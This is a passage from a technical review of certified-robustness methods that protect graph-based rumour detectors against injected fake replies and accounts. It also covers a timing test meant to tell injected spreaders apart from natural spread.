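A typical Twitter15 cascade has 30 replies when researchers leave out retweets, and a typical Weibo cascade has 800. With p at 0.01, about 74% of the copies of a 30-reply cascade contain only the source post, so a certificate against 68 added posts mostly reflects the detector ignoring replies.

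The method looks more promising on Weibo. Zhang and colleagues' language-model attack added 50 replies to cascades of about 800 posts. With p at 0.01, each thinned copy has about eight replies, and a rumour is provably safe from any 50 added posts if the detector recognises it in at least 83% of the copies.

This kind of certificate cannot usefully cover an attack like GAFSI, which can double the number of a story's sharers. A certificate against r added posts requires (1 − p)^r to be more than one half, where p is the probability that a reply or share is kept in a thinned copy. If the original cascade has only r replies or shares, (1 − p)^r is also the proportion of thinned copies that keep none of them. More than half of the copies then contain only the source post, so the detector gives them all the same label, and that label wins the vote. On such a cascade, the smoothed detector therefore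 always gives the same verdict as one that uses only the source post.

### Missing posts, and posts already in the record

The same method gives a stronger guarantee against missing posts than against added ones. If r replies are missing, the detector's share of wrong votes can rise from 1 − q to at most (1 − q)/(1 − p)^r. With p at 0.1 and q at 0.8, the verdict is guaranteed to stay the same when up to eight replies are removed, but only when up to four are added.

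*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) found the same asymmetry in practice. It certified a GNN against changes to node features, using copies of the graph that each dropped 80% of the features. On average, it certified predictions against 18.7 removed features but only 2.1 added ones.

They also point out that the graph a platform sees may already contain an attacker's links. The platform can then use the guarantee for missing posts to check whether the verdict would have been different without them. If 99% of the thinned copies of a suspicious cascade agree, removing any 37 of its replies would leave the verdict unchanged, even with p at 0.1. This is consistent with the limit of six added posts, because seven well-chosen posts might overturn a correct verdict but couldn't make 99% of the copies agree on the wrong one.

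These guarantees depend on the original posts staying unchanged. A detector that uses the platform's reply count breaks this condition, because the count still includes fake replies that the method has deleted from a copy. Inferred links also break it unless researchers infer them again in every thinned copy, since a hoaxer's account can become Eve's presumed source by sharing just before she does. Honest people's replies to fake accounts also count towards r if they would not otherwise have written them. The source post has no protection, because the hoaxer wrote it and every copy includes it.

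The platform must also estimate q by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. Bojchevski and colleagues used 99% confidence and a million random copies for their graph tests. A platform could use far fewer copies for posts where the detector gives nearly all of them the same label, but it would still have to run the detector many times per post.

### What the published certificates cover

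The closest published work to deleting replies comes from malware detection. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) randomly deleted bytes from computer programs and proved how many bytes an attacker could insert, delete or replace without changing the verdict. With 90% of the bytes deleted, no six edits could change the verdict on the median program, and with 99% deleted, no 68 edits could. These are the highest values the method allows at those deletion rates.

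On one dataset, a detector that read a random 1% of each file was 98.1% accurate, compared with 98.9% for an ordinary detector that read everything. On another dataset, the accuracies were 86.9% and 98.9%. The first result is possible because programs are long. Judging by the reported figures, a typical file has about a quarter of a million bytes, so a detector that reads 1% still reads about 2,600 bytes.

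Huang and colleagues also changed the voting rule, which could help with rumours. Suppose a post counts as a rumour when the detector classifies more than a fifth of its copies as rumours. With p at 0.1, a rumour that the detector recognises in every copy then stays flagged after any 15 additions, instead of six. But an ordinary post needs more than four fifths of the votes to be cleared, so its certificate covers two additions at most. This would make it easier for a hoaxer to discredit a true story.

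In a user-post graph, one account can add many shares, so an attacker's shares are more likely to all disappear if the method deletes whole accounts than if it deletes individual shares. Suppose three fake accounts have five shares each. If the method deletes each share with probability 0.9, all the fake shares disappear in only 21% of copies, which is too few for a certificate. If it deletes whole accounts at the same rate, they disappear in 73%. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) combines both kinds of deletion. Its guarantee covers an attacker who can add a limited number of nodes, with any features but only a few links each. In one test with ten added nodes of up to five links each, the method guaranteed correct predictions for 35% of nodes, or 55% with a variant designed for poisoning. Two earlier methods adapted for comparison guaranteed none.

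Certifying a detector against the 170 accounts in Wang and colleagues' PolitiFact campaign would be much harder. Each copy could keep at most about 0.4% of the accounts, or seven or eight of the average story's 1,850 sharers. The detector would also need a higher share of correct votes, because the campaign used accounts with existing histories, and certifying against changes in an existing account's behaviour is harder than certifying against a new account.

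*AGNNCert* (Li and Wang, 2025) divides a graph into groups by a fixed rule instead of random sampling. The detector classifies each group separately, and the most common label becomes the final result. In one version, each added node can change the label of at most one group, however many links the node has. Suppose the rule divides the replies to a rumour among 31 groups, and the detector labels 25 of the groups "rumour". Nine added replies can change at most nine labels, so "rumour" keeps a majority of at least 16 to 15. This guarantee holds with certainty, but each group contains only about one reply in 31. The method would also need adapting for cascades, because the source post would otherwise end up in just one group.

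Li and Wang could guarantee the correct label for about 60% of graphs when the attacker was limited to ten changes across the whole graph. They assume the attacker knows the graph and every weight in the detector, which makes the attacker much stronger than most hoaxers. But the guarantee ends once the number of changes passes the limit, and a hoaxer with plenty of accounts can exceed it.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, apply the same idea to training data. They divide every training graph into groups and train a separate classifier for each group, so that a poisoned node or link reaches only some of the classifiers. The guarantee covers changes to nodes, links and features, but not to labels, because every group inherits the label of its graph and one false label would reach all the classifiers. The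 backdoor that Jin and colleagues planted in rumour cascades changed labels as well as adding posts, so the guarantee would not have covered it.

Some certificates cover something other than a single verdict. *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) considers an attacker who adds nodes to change as many predictions as possible among a set of targets, which resembles a campaign for several false stories at once. *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) certifies whether chosen users stay in the same community. It also proves that its kind of random noise allows no larger guarantee without assumptions about the method that finds the communities. The deletion bound for cascades likewise can't be improved without assumptions about the detector, because a detector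 that failed whenever at least one added post survived would lose exactly as many votes as the bound allows.

No one seems to have published a test of any of these certificates on rumour cascades. Bojchevski and colleagues use fake news detection as their opening example, but they ran their graph tests on citation networks. Existing methods are enough for a first experiment. Researchers could thin the Weibo cascades, train Bi-GCN on the thinned copies and report how many rumours it provably still catches after 10, 20 or 50 added replies. They should also run a detector that reads only the source post, for comparison.

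### Telling injected spreaders from natural spread

A certificate limits the effect of fake posts without identifying them. If a hoaxer's accounts post exactly what honest accounts would have posted, at the same times, no test can identify the fake posts, because the record is identical to an honest one. Real hoaxers may be less careful, and a sudden arrival of new accounts might leave traces in the timing of posts.

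In *Virality detection and control strategies in rumor models*, Rifà, Vicens and Cozzo (2026) looked for such traces in a simulated network of 1,000 users with about ten contacts each. Each user doesn't know the rumour, is spreading it, or is a "stifler" who knows it but has stopped spreading it. Spreaders pass the rumour to contacts who don't know it, and become stiflers after meeting other spreaders or stiflers. Stiflers eventually forget the rumour and can then learn it again.

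In the simulations, a rumour took off either because people suddenly became more likely to pass it on or because 50 spreaders arrived from outside. The researchers measured autocorrelation, which is how closely the number of spreaders at one moment tracks the number some time later. Over a single time step, the two cases were too similar to tell apart. Over longer gaps, the autocorrelation rose and fell in shrinking waves when people had become more likely to pass the rumour on, but simply decayed when spreaders had been added.

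An approximate version of the model helps to explain the waves. Let a be the rate at which ignorant users become spreaders, b the rate at which spreaders become stiflers, and δ the rate at which stiflers forget. Waves appear when this quantity is negative:

(a + b + δ)² − 4(ab + aδ + bδ)

If all three rates are 1, the quantity is 9 − 12 = −3, so there are waves. If the rumour has died out, a is 0 and the quantity becomes (b − δ)², which can't be negative, so waves require a rumour that keeps circulating. The argument doesn't cover injected accounts that never stop spreading, because they keep a above 0. The only evidence for those accounts comes from the simulations.

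The test depends just as much on forgetting. If δ is 0, the quantity is (a − b)², and no rumour produces waves, even if it spreads naturally. The test may therefore fail on a story that people share once and never return to. The approximation also treats neighbours as independent of each other, which leads to at least one wrong prediction. It implies that faster forgetting makes it harder for a rumour to persist, but in the simulations faster forgetting made it easier.

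Rifà and colleagues tried the method on tweets about the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. After the official announcement, the waves in the number of new spreaders became shorter, which in their model fits people passing the news on more readily. Other researchers had reached a similar conclusion with more elaborate simulations. But the announcement also brought in many new users through the news media, and nobody knows how much of the change came from them and how much from readier sharing. Hourly tweet counts also rise and fall because people sleep, so waves in such data need not come from the spread of a rumour.

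Even if the test worked reliably, it would not distinguish a bought campaign from a television broadcast, since both bring in spreaders from outside. It also needs a long series of counts, which a cascade of 30 replies is too short to provide.
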